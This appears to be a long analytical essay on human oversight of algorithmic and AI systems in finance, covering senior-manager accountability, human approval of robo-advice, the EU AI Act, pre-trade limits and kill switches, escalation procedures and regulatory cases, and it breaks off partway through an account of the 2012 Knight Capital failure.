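In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, concluded that UK regulators were not doing enough about AI in finance. It recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year on matters including the "level of assurance expected from senior managers" for harm caused through AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Some witnesses called the FCA's approach "reactive" and said it left firms with little practical clarity, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that lawyers were also calling on the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures.

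The authorities' responses came out on 16 April. The Treasury replied that existing rules already required firms to manage technology risks, and the Bank of England rejected the charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA relied on its 2024 AI Update, which explains how the senior managers regime and other existing rules apply to AI. It committed to publishing examples of good and poor practice rather than new rules.

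The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, with governance and accountability as one of its three main subjects. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in an article published by LawFuel as *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), advised firms to compare their own uses of AI with the FCA's examples and to have evidence ready for supervisors. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, included a press alert that summarised the FCA's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms and that lawyers expected a crackdown.

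These findings count against the view that naming managers is enough, because the UK has named them for years and accountability for AI was still unclear. Buckley and colleagues could reply that they want managers' responsibilities to mention AI explicitly, which goes further than the UK's rules. The findings are consistent with that reply, but also with the explanation that a firm can fill in a statement of responsibilities without changing how it works.

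The FCA met the committee's deadline but may not have met its main request. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the findings did little to clarify what regulators expect. In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), he argued that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. On 24 November the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page on AI agents. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reported that accountability stays with the regulated firm and its senior management, even when an outside company supplies the technology. The FCA also plans a "policy sprint" on agents with technology companies and financial firms. Managers may have to wait for its results to learn how much testing an agent needs.

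In July 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification rules out of legislation so that regulators could set simpler ones, as part of a plan to halve the regime's burden on firms. The FCA proposed giving firms up to six months to report changes to a statement of responsibilities. This would reduce paperwork, but it could leave the FCA with an out-of-date record of who is responsible for a system that changes every week.

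### Whether anyone can answer for the whole system

The Treasury Committee also wanted guidance on how far senior managers should be expected to understand AI, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. Buckley and colleagues raise a related objection to their own argument, which is that if a regulator cannot see inside a model, a senior manager who had no part in its data or code may not be able to either. There may be no single person who understands the model, its data, the trading strategy and the exchange's systems.

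The usual reply is that the officer's duty is to organise competent control, which does not require understanding every part. UK senior managers may delegate, but they must take reasonable steps to choose a suitable person and check that the person does the job. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms and to stay in continuous contact with people who know the technical details. When FINRA introduced its registration rule, it said in Regulatory Notice 16-21 that it wanted firms to identify one or more people who knew both the intended strategy and how the software implemented it. In the example above, the officer did not need to know how the model weighed its inputs, because the approver knew what the model depended on and a trader could stop it.

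However, I find no good answer in that reply for a firm that rents a model when nobody on its staff knows in detail how the model works and the developer may change it without much notice.

The reply works best when someone in the firm has the knowledge. If no one does, competent control probably means narrowing what the model may do, or not using it at all. Buckley and colleagues report that senior finance professionals, including some at major Australian banks, have accepted assurances from AI developers that they would not have accepted from other suppliers. A manager who must answer personally for the purchase has more reason to insist on a proper explanation, provided that liability changes behaviour, which is disputed.

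Buckley and colleagues accept that naming one person might also deter good managers from taking the job and lead colleagues to watch each other less closely. They suggest a compromise in which the board keeps some core duties collectively and individuals answer for the rest. This would fit the preference in RTS 6 for not depending too heavily on one person.

Even a very good officer oversees the system, not each decision it makes. At a robo-adviser, the officer might approve the questionnaire, the table of portfolios and every update, yet never see a recommendation that puts a retired customer's savings into the wrong fund.

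## The view that a person must approve consequential decisions

Supporters of this view want a person to approve any decision that could seriously affect a customer before it takes effect. Such a reviewer might have stopped the recommendation made to the retired customer. Few people ask for this approval in fast trading, where it would end the business, so the argument is mainly about investment advice.

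Suppose a 61-year-old customer tells a robo-adviser that she earns a good salary, will retire in six years and wouldn't sell if the market fell. The software recommends putting 70% of her portfolio in shares. She plans to lend her son $80,000 for a house next spring, but the questionnaire has no question about such plans. A human adviser might have learned of the loan by asking what the money was for. The firm could add a question, but long forms make people click without reading, and no form covers every circumstance that matters, such as a divorce, an illness or a family loan.

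Mistakes in software also repeat. In *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) tells robo-advisers to consider the widespread loss that one flawed algorithm could cause, and warns that an insurer may treat all the resulting losses as a single claim. If 4,000 customers lose $1,000 each and the policy pays at most $2 million per claim, the firm must pay the other $2 million itself. A reviewer who spots the fault in the tenth case could protect the remaining 3,990 customers if the firm has not yet sent their recommendations. Advice is rarely urgent, so the firm can usually hold recommendations for review.

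Approval is a weak check when the reviewer sees only the questionnaire, because the reviewer then has no more information about the son's house than the software has. ASIC gives an example of a service that avoids this problem. When the service's software detects that a customer's circumstances are more complicated than usual, it stops and alerts a human adviser. The adviser contacts the customer, checks the answers already entered, fills the gaps and then gives the advice. This takes much longer than approving a recommendation on a screen, but it is probably where a person adds the most.

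### How close the rules come to requiring approval

Hong Kong's rules come closest to this view. The SFC issued its circular on generative AI language models on 12 November 2024, with immediate effect. Firms were already using such models to answer clients' questions, write research reports and inform investment decisions, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024). The SFC classes investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses that need extra safeguards, according to Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong's new SFC circular on GenAI language models*. One safeguard is a human in the loop, who should check the model's output for factual accuracy before the firm passes it to the user.

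A recommendation can be factually accurate but unsuitable. A model could describe a bond fund's fees, holdings and past returns accurately and still recommend it to someone who needs the money soon. The circular's human in the loop is mainly there to catch invented facts, but a Hong Kong firm also has a separate duty to make suitable recommendations, so a sensible reviewer would check both.

MinterEllison's *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI in High-Risk* notes that the circular also covers only language models, including those in third-party products. A robo-adviser that matches risk scores to portfolios with a fixed table falls outside it. Within a firm, it is hard to decide which uses are "high-risk". DigiconAsia points out that a model used only to summarise long documents for staff can still affect what clients receive. An analyst who relies on a bad summary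 may write bad research, and a reviewer who checks the research against the same summary will not find the error.

ASIC expects a suitably qualified person to review a sample of the advice, but does not require a person to approve each piece. The reviewer should use judgement rather than tick boxes. Reviews should be frequent at first and stricter after any change to the algorithm. If an error is likely to cause losses or break the law, the firm should stop giving advice until it has fixed the fault, then identify the affected customers and compensate those who lost money. ASIC also requires at least one responsible manager to meet the training standards for human advisers.

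Paul Resnik, whose company FinaMetrica sold risk-profiling tools to advisers, thought these standards were low. In Money Management's *ASIC robo guidance not adequate*, he objected that a firm needs only one person who understands the algorithm and one who can review the advice, and that the same person can do both. Resnik had a commercial interest in stricter profiling, but ASIC's text does allow one person to fill both roles. A single reviewer who also helped to design the algorithm may overlook the same problems in its advice that they overlooked in its design.

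In the EU, a firm that gives advice or manages a portfolio must assess whether each recommendation or trade suits the client, and using software does not reduce its responsibility. Under ESMA's suitability guidelines, robo-advisers should tell clients how far people are involved and whether they can ask to speak to a person. The guidelines cover testing, change control and suspension in much the same way as ASIC's. ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the provision of retail* (2024) applies the existing rules to AI. ESMA wants controls on the accuracy of the information that goes into a system and frequent checks on what the system has told clients, but it does not ask for a person to approve each recommendation.

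ESMA identified one way human approval could become meaningless. Its statement covers staff who use public chatbots at work, even if their managers don't know. An adviser could copy a chatbot's answer and give it to a client who is paying for the adviser's own judgement.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and every form of AI, including agents. The expectations on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 2028 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will consult again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents.

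According to Chambers and Partners' *Fintech 2026* (2026), MAS's November 2025 draft had firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it, meaning how far people were involved in the process. A robo-adviser that trades unsupervised would rate higher on reliance than a tool whose suggestions an adviser checks. This is sensible, but it could tempt a firm to lower its rating by adding a reviewer who approves everything. MAS seems to have anticipated this. Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026) reports that, under the draft's human oversight provisions, firms should allow for decision fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) and should document when people intervene. An examiner would have reason to question an intervention record that shows no refusals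 in a year.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

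Article 14 requires that the person overseeing a system be able to overrule it, which they could do after a decision takes effect, but it does not generally require anyone to approve the decision first. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border work.

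Most trading and robo-advice falls outside the Act's high-risk list. In private finance, the list covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. A bank could therefore use one model to decide whether a customer may borrow €10,000 and another to invest the same customer's €200,000 in savings, and only the lending model would come under Article 14. The Act aims to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its drafters evidently counted exclusion from credit as such a harm, but not a badly chosen fund. A robo-adviser could still be high-risk for another reason, such as trying to infer customers' emotions from their voices. A firm whose chatbot talks to customers must make sure they know they are dealing with an AI system, whether or not it is high-risk.

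Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may help some customers. It restricts decisions that a firm makes solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The firm can still make them if a contract requires it or the customer explicitly consents, but the customer can then ask for a person to intervene. Moving someone's life savings into shares might be significant enough, while a routine $600 rebalancing probably isn't. Even where the right applies, the customer has to notice a problem and ask for help.

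### Eleven reviewers, or thirty-three hours

Suppose a robo-adviser rebalances 50,000 accounts every month and a person takes two minutes to approve each rebalancing. The reviews would take about 1,667 hours a month, which is the work of about 11 full-time reviewers at 150 hours each. At $60 an hour, they would cost $100,000 a month, or $24 per account per year. A firm that charges 0.25% earns $25 a year on a $10,000 account, so review would take almost the whole fee. On a $200,000 account it would take about 5%. Requiring approval for every account would therefore mostly hurt small savers, who are the least likely to be able to afford a human adviser.

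If software flags the 2% of accounts that look unusual, the review work falls to about 33 hours, and the firm can then do it properly.

| What the firm reviews each month | Accounts | Minutes each | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rebalancing | 50,000 | 2 | 1,667 | 11.1 |
| The flagged 2% | 1,000 | 2 | 33 | 0.2 |
| The flagged 2%, with a phone call | 1,000 | 20 | 333 | 2.2 |
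| A random sample of the rest | 500 | 2 | 17 | 0.1 |

A 20-minute phone call could reveal the loan to the son. Two minutes with the questionnaire could not, however many accounts the firm covered.

Much then depends on what triggers a flag. ASIC's guidance suggests two good triggers, although it presents them as ways to filter customers before they get advice. The first is inconsistent answers, such as when a customer wants both no risk of loss and a 10% annual return. The firm should then contact the customer, let them correct their answers or turn them away. The second is a need that the service doesn't cover, such as advice on whether to pay off a mortgage first. ASIC says it is more likely to scrutinise a service in which every customer gets advice, since some should have been filtered out.

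For existing accounts, changes in the customer's life are probably a better reason for human review than the size of a trade. A large withdrawal, a new retirement date or a five-year-old questionnaire all suggest that the software may be using outdated information. A jump of two or more risk levels since the last recommendation also deserves review, as does a sale that would create a large tax bill. New customers and accounts affected by a recent software update should get extra attention for a few weeks.

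Triggers that compare a customer with similar customers miss errors that affect the whole group. If an update gives everyone over 60 too many shares, none of them will look unusual next to the others. Treating the 2% as a quota is also a mistake, because software that always picks the 1,000 strangest accounts will pick the same number however many accounts have problems. With fixed triggers, the number of flags can rise, and a rise from 1,000 to 4,000 is a good reason to hold the whole batch until someone finds the cause.

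A firm also needs to know how many errors its triggers miss. If 500 of the 50,000 rebalancings are wrong for the customer and the triggers catch 300 of them, which would be a very good result, the other 200 are scattered among 49,000 accounts that nobody has reviewed. Reviewing a random sample of 500 of those accounts would take 17 hours and find two errors on average. That is too few for a precise monthly estimate, but over a year the firm would learn roughly how many it was missing.

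Triggers also go out of date. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a November letter to Singapore's *The Business Times*, urged banks to check again whether their escalation points still match the risks as AI agents take on new tasks. Triggers written for rebalancing would catch little if the same software began to recommend new funds.

### Three faults that went before the SEC

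Three of the SEC's cases against robo-advisers provide a useful test of human approval. In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The service charged no advisory fee, but its portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash. Schwab's affiliated bank lent out that cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Schwab told clients that a disciplined method set the amount of cash, but its own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower their returns for the same level of risk.

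Someone reviewing Schwab's recommendations one at a time would very probably have approved them, because each portfolio matched the template for that client's risk score. An independent adviser might have asked why a 30-year-old needed so much cash, but a Schwab employee whose job was to compare portfolios with templates had no reason to. The problem was in the templates, and the people who approved them and the disclosures were the ones who could have prevented it.

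The SEC's December 2018 case against Wealthfront concerned tax-loss harvesting, which means selling an investment at a loss to reduce the client's tax bill and buying something similar. US tax law disallows the loss in a wash sale, where the client buys substantially the same investment within 30 days before or after the sale. Wealthfront told clients that it would monitor their accounts for trades that might trigger a wash sale. The SEC found that it did not, and that over more than three years wash sales occurred in at least 31% of enrolled accounts. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered misleading promotion.

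A reviewer might have caught the fault here, but not by looking at the sale alone. A good sale on 1 March becomes a wash sale if the software buys the same fund back on 20 March. The reviewer would have had to check every purchase against the past month's sales, which software can do more cheaply and without lapses in attention. Still, with wash sales in nearly a third of the accounts, a careful reviewer who read the full trading history of 20 clients would almost certainly have found some.

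Betterment paid $9 million in April 2023, also over tax-loss harvesting. It had reduced how often its software scanned some accounts for losses, from every day to every other day, without telling clients. Coding errors also stopped the software from harvesting some losses at all. The SEC said the problems had affected more than 25,000 accounts and cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits, an average of about $160 per account. No reviewer of proposed trades could have caught this, because the fault was in trades the software never proposed. Someone would have had to compare what the software did with what Betterment had promised.

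Approving each recommendation would thus have caught at most one of the three faults, and a design review would have been more likely to catch all of them. But this is weaker evidence against approval than it seems, because the SEC tends to bring cases about statements and practices that affect thousands of clients. A single customer who gets the wrong portfolio is more likely to complain to the firm or never find out, so these cases are little help in estimating how often a reviewer would prevent that kind of harm.

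### What happens to advice when a person has the final say

The most direct evidence comes from a field experiment at a large European savings bank, reported in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025). Some customers received investment advice from an AI system alone, and others received advice from a banker who worked with the AI and had the final say. The bankers did not make the advice worse, which is a risk when people can override a good model. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, especially on riskier investments, and they ended up better off as a result.

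Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, but not because they thought the banker had improved it. The researchers attribute most of the effect to the emotional appeal of a person's involvement. This helped customers because the advice was good. If it had been bad, the banker's involvement would presumably still have led more of them to follow it, so a reviewer who approves everything may be worse than no reviewer.

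Research on other kinds of work suggests that a reviewer is more likely to improve decisions when people do the task better than the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining the two tended to improve results when people alone did better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI alone did better.

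The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since, so a typical reviewer will now beat a model on fewer financial questions. But a better model still can't account for a loan that the customer hasn't mentioned. This is a good argument for sending reviewers the cases in which a person can find out something new, and for not asking them to second-guess forecasts.

Human advisers may also pay less attention to personal circumstances than supporters of human approval assume. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, studied Canadian households whose advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year. Clients' characteristics, including their age, risk tolerance and investment horizon, explained only about 12% of the variation in how much of their money was in shares. Adding the identity of the adviser raised this to about 30%, and an adviser's personal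 portfolio strongly predicted what the clients held. A client who switched adviser might therefore get a different portfolio without any change in circumstances. A robo-adviser at least gives the same answer to two people who fill in the form identically.

The person who approves a trade can be the customer instead of someone at the firm. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studied a robo-adviser for French employee savings plans that suggested trades and left savers free to ignore them. When a portfolio moved too far from its target, the service sent the saver an alert. Savers who used the service paid more attention to their investments and stayed closer to their targets. The study compared them mainly with people who managed their own savings, so it does not show that customer approval works better than full automation. But asking for approval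 costs the firm almost nothing, and the customer is the only person certain to know about personal circumstances that could affect the decision, such as buying a house.

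## The view that software limits come first, while people set, watch and stop

Supporters of this view conclude that protection in fast trading has to be automatic, because neither a saver nor a professional reviewer can approve ten orders a second. A firm's computer can check an order's price and size in a few microseconds (millionths of a second). A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a light coming on, and a computer could run tens of thousands of these checks in that time. People are better used for slower work, such as deciding how much the firm can afford to lose and whether an odd pattern is a good reason to stop trading.

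Limits also work on software that nobody understands. They apply to orders rather than models, so a firm can contain a model without first explaining it. This is a large advantage as models become harder to explain.

The US SEC wrote this approach into its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers with access to an exchange to reject any order that would put a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size is outside set limits. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of executed trades.

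*Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) gives the SEC staff's reading of the rule. Staff reject "chase and cancel", in which a firm lets a bad order reach the market and immediately tries to cancel it, because another trader's order may match it first. Staff consider manual checks enough only if no electronic system handles the order before the trade, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand.

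Unlike the EU's RTS 6, the Market Access Rule doesn't mention kill switches or set a deadline for alerts. It was already in force when Knight Capital's faulty software flooded the market with orders in 2012, so requiring limits doesn't guarantee that a firm puts them in the right place. In June 2026 the SEC proposed amending the rule as part of a wider repeal, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The amendments would remove references to another rule that the SEC wants to abolish. The Market Access Rule refers to that rule only in an exception for brokers that route orders on an exchange's behalf, so the amendments shouldn't affect its limits.

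### The limits an order has to pass

The fund in the earlier example bought its shares through child orders of 500, each worth $20,000 at $40 a share. Article 15 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires several kinds of automatic checks on such orders.

A price collar blocks an order priced too far from a reference price. If a share last traded at $40 and the collar is 5%, the software rejects any order to buy above $42. This catches errors such as a misplaced decimal point.

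A maximum order value and a maximum order volume catch different mistakes. Suppose the limits are $50,000 and 2,000 shares. The fund's child orders are within both. An order for 5,000 shares at $2 each is worth only $10,000, but it exceeds the volume limit. An order for 500 shares at $900 each is within the volume limit, but it is worth $450,000 and exceeds the value limit.

Message limits cap how often a system may submit, change or cancel orders. A program that places and cancels the same small order 5,000 times a minute puts a heavy load on the exchange, but limits on price and value won't stop it because it may never buy anything.

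A throttle counts how many times a strategy has run. If a strategy normally trades 20 times an hour, the firm might set the throttle at 60. At the sixtieth trade, the system switches the strategy off until the designated staff member restarts it.

If these checks fail, the firm still has the kill switch. Article 12 requires the firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm, partly so that it doesn't have to cancel every order to stop one faulty program.

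Using the switch can also cause losses. Suppose a firm has bought $10 million of shares and its software is about to sell futures to protect them against a fall in the market. The switch cancels the futures orders and leaves the shares unprotected. Article 14 therefore requires a policy on when to use the switch and a plan for managing the positions that remain. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

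### Hard blocks, soft blocks and exceptions

A trader's error at Citigroup caused a flash crash in Nordic share markets in May 2022. EU supervisors followed up in 2024 with a joint review of firms' pre-trade controls. ESMA (2026) reports that most firms had these controls, but that their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA issued its February 2026 briefing partly in response.

ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. A block that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as hard. Traders must not be able to get round a hard block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones, and any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance functions.

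A soft block uses the same measures with lower thresholds. A firm with a hard block at $50,000 might set the soft block at $40,000, so that a trader gets a warning about an order for $45,000 but can still send it. ESMA recommends that the trader have to do something to dismiss the warning, such as entering the order again. If one click were enough, traders would probably soon dismiss warnings out of habit.

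Under RTS 6, a designated person may let a blocked order through only temporarily, for one specific trade in exceptional circumstances, and the risk function must verify the exception. American brokers have more freedom. According to SEC staff, they may raise a credit limit after orders have hit it if they follow their procedures and record the reasons.

FINRA (2025) found that some brokers changed limits during the day without approval or a recorded justification, or had no procedure to make sure that temporary increases expired. Without such a procedure, a limit raised for one busy morning can stay high for months. Other brokers exempted certain order types from their price controls, or let an exchange set their limits.

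### Setting the limits, and what AI changes

A limit has to be loose enough to allow legitimate orders but tight enough to catch errors. A 3% collar on a share that moves 6% when the company reports its profits will block sensible trades on the day the firm most needs to trade. ESMA wants the trading, risk and compliance functions to set limits together, with help from IT, and to justify them with quantitative data. Traders know the market but have an interest in loose limits, so there is good reason to involve the other functions.

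Firms should also count how often each control triggers. A limit that hasn't triggered for a year may be well chosen or useless, and the firm can find out which by putting deliberately wrong orders through a test system. ESMA expects firms to test a control when they design it, after any major change to it, and after an event that suggests it may have failed.

Machine learning makes it harder to choose the limits. A firm can often work out the largest order that a fixed rule could produce, but it usually can't do this for a neural network. ESMA nevertheless tells firms to consider the potential impact of the full range of signals that their trading systems act on. A firm that can't establish that range could base its limits on the loss it can bear instead of on what it expects the model to do.

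The location of the limits also matters. ESMA suggests writing hard blocks into the algorithm where possible, while the FCA found that many firms run their checks on a separate internal server. For an AI agent that can edit its own code, the separate server looks much safer.

RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but ESMA wants supervisors to check how firms have considered AI in the yearly self-assessment that Article 9 requires. The risk function draws up the report, and internal audit reviews it, if the firm has one. ESMA wants the firm to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether it complies with each.

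Compliance staff must have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. ESMA also concludes from this duty that the algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. The law firm CMS observes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable. ESMA evidently doesn't accept that good limits remove the need to understand the model.

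### The people who watch

Under Article 16, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor its trading as it happens. So must the risk function, or an independent control function that can challenge the trader. ESMA considers the head of the trading desk not independent enough for this second role, and the IT department unsuitable because it normally lacks the power to challenge a trader.

The FCA's 2025 review is the best recent evidence of how this works in the UK. All ten firms reviewed had adequate pre-trade controls, and most adjusted them to the type of algorithm and asset. The weaknesses were mostly outside the controls themselves. Some compliance staff didn't understand how the controls worked, so they were less able to challenge anyone. Some firms tested their algorithms in too narrow a range of market conditions, or relied mainly on surveillance after the trade to address the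 risk of market abuse.

The FCA obtained attestations, or formal confirmations, from two of the firms to make sure they made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The sample was small, with ten firms, all trading specialists, and controls may well be weaker at firms where algorithms are a sideline. But the review suggests that a firm can install good limits more easily than it can keep enough people who understand them.

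### An escalation ladder

An alert is useful only if the person who receives it knows what to do next. ESMA expects written procedures for events such as repeated blocks or a triggered throttle, with responses proportionate to the disruption that could follow. The table shows how an EU or UK trading firm might arrange this.

| Example trigger | Who gets the alert, and when | Who may stop trading without permission | Who may restart it | Who hears outside the firm |
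|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order reaches 80% of a limit (soft block) | The trader, before the order leaves | The trader | The trader, after entering the order again with a reason | Nobody |
| One hard block, or three soft blocks in ten minutes | The trader and the risk monitor, within 5 seconds | Either of them | The trader, with the risk monitor's agreement | Nobody, if no faulty order got out |
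| A throttle triggers | The trader and the risk monitor, within 5 seconds; the head of risk, within 5 minutes | The software has already stopped the strategy | A designated person outside the desk, once someone has found the cause | The exchange at once, if faulty orders reached it |
| The firm's positions don't match the exchange's records, or nobody answers an alert for 60 seconds | Everyone above; the responsible senior manager, within 15 minutes | Anyone on monitoring duty, with the kill switch | The senior manager, with written agreement from risk | The exchange at once; the regulator the same day if the fault is serious |
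| Surveillance software flags possible manipulation | A surveillance analyst, by the start of the next trading day; compliance, the same day if the analyst can't explain the orders | Compliance | Compliance | The regulator, without delay once the suspicion is reasonable |

RTS 6 is the source of the five-second alerts, the independent monitor, the designated person who restarts a throttled strategy and the next-day surveillance alerts. The other times and thresholds are examples, and a firm that trades ten times a day could reasonably allow more time.

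The ladder makes it easier to stop trading than to restart it. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs the firm $20,000 in missed trades, while a real fault that runs for another five minutes costs $2 million. Stopping is then better if the chance of a real fault is above about 1%. A junior employee who has to ask permission will usually wait for much stronger evidence than that. Restarting is rarely as urgent, and restarting before anyone has found the cause may repeat the fault.

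The people on the escalation ladder also need to be able to reach each other. RTS 6 requires compliance staff either to have direct access to the kill switch or to be in contact at all times with the people who do. The firm must also periodically test its emergency contacts, including those for outside trading hours. If another company supplies the algorithm, ESMA says the contract should let the firm suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

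Under RTS 6, regulators and exchanges must be able to reach a firm's monitoring staff at all times, but the firm has no general deadline for reporting a malfunction to regulators or exchanges. Other rules partly fill this gap. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a firm must notify its regulator of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. In the UK, a firm has much the same duty of disclosure as its senior managers, and it is sensible for the firm to call the FCA before it knows the full cause of a malfunction.

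### When a suspicious order goes to the regulator

Firms that arrange or execute trades have a separate duty to report possible market abuse. Article 16 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a version of which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires them to look for suspicious orders. Once a firm reasonably suspects insider dealing or market manipulation, it must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report without delay, even if it has no proof or the order never led to a trade.

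Suppose an algorithm places 30 large sell orders in a minute, cancels them all as the price slips, and then buys. The surveillance software produces an alert by the next morning. RTS 6 requires the software to be able to replay the orders, so an analyst can see what other traders saw. The analyst must also check the firm's other trading. If another desk made money from the fall in price, the pattern looks more suspicious. The analyst passes the case to compliance, which decides whether to submit a report.

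The next-day deadline applies to the alert, not the report. A firm that leaves an alert unopened for a week may not yet have formed a suspicion, but it would probably be breaching its separate duty to follow up alerts effectively. Slow investigation, which the FCA found at some firms, is therefore a serious weakness. Closing alerts too readily is another, and some firms in the FCA's review addressed it by rechecking a random sample of closed alerts.

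If the suspicious algorithm belongs to the firm, an analyst may have to report a colleague's most profitable strategy. This is presumably why RTS 6 requires risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms.

### Orders that each look normal

The main objection to relying on limits is that many harmful orders look normal individually. Suppose a fault stops the fund's software from recording its purchases. After reaching its target of 200,000 shares, it keeps buying 500 more, ten times a second. Each order passes every check on price and size. If staff take 65 seconds to get an alert and stop the software, it will have bought 325,000 unwanted shares for $13 million.

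Cumulative limits work well in this case. ESMA expects firms to apply their limits to both the parent order and its child orders, and to compare the running total of child orders with the size of the parent. A limit on that total would block the first child order that took it above 200,000 shares. The total must not come from the faulty software, though, or it will be wrong too. Article 17 of RTS 6 helps because it requires firms to compare their own trading logs with records from exchanges and brokers, in real time where those records arrive in real time.

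Price limits also need to catch cumulative moves. If each order bids 1% above the last trade and fills at that price, a 5% collar around the last trade never triggers, but ten trades raise the price from $40 to $44.18. RTS 6 requires collars that also work over a period of time. A 5% collar measured from the starting price would block the fifth order, at $42.04. FINRA lists a similar check among the practices it found effective, in which a broker compares later child orders with the market price at the time the first one was sent.

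Separate limits on each system can also let a firm's total position grow too large. If three algorithms may each buy $5 million of the same share, the firm could buy $15 million without breaking any limit. FINRA found firms that relied on several stand-alone systems and never checked the combined total. The SEC's staff accept separate limits for each exchange if they add up to the broker's overall limit.

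Manipulation is harder to block because the harm comes from the pattern of orders. Each of the 30 sell orders in the earlier example could be a genuine attempt to sell. Surveillance may detect the pattern the next morning, in time to prevent a repeat but too late for the traders who sold at the lower price. Cumulative limits also do little when several firms run similar models and all sell at once, since each firm sees only its own total. Exchanges can pause trading in a share when its price moves too far, and RTS 6 requires that staff get an alert if their own algorithm triggers such a pause.

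Limits are least useful for investment advice. The robo-adviser whose customer planned to lend money to her son would have sent small orders at fair prices, which would have passed every control in RTS 6. A firm could also write limits for advice, such as a hard block on any portfolio with more than 60% in shares for a customer who will retire within five years. That block would not have applied to the robo-adviser's customer, because she was six years from retirement.

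## Can a person notice and stop a failing system in time?

A fault that gets past a firm's limits keeps running until somebody notices it and stops the system. Regulators have published detailed accounts of two such failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citigroup in 2022. Knight's senior staff saw trouble as soon as the market opened, but the firm took about 45 minutes to stop it. At Citigroup, monitoring staff did not act on hundreds of alerts, and the trader who had made the error found it while checking something else.

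### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012, while Knight was preparing for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, a technician copied new code to the servers that ran its order router but missed one of the eight. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

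The eighth server still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled an order. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not test Power Peg again. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, so an order for the new programme that reached the eighth server would start Power Peg, which would no longer stop once the order was filled.

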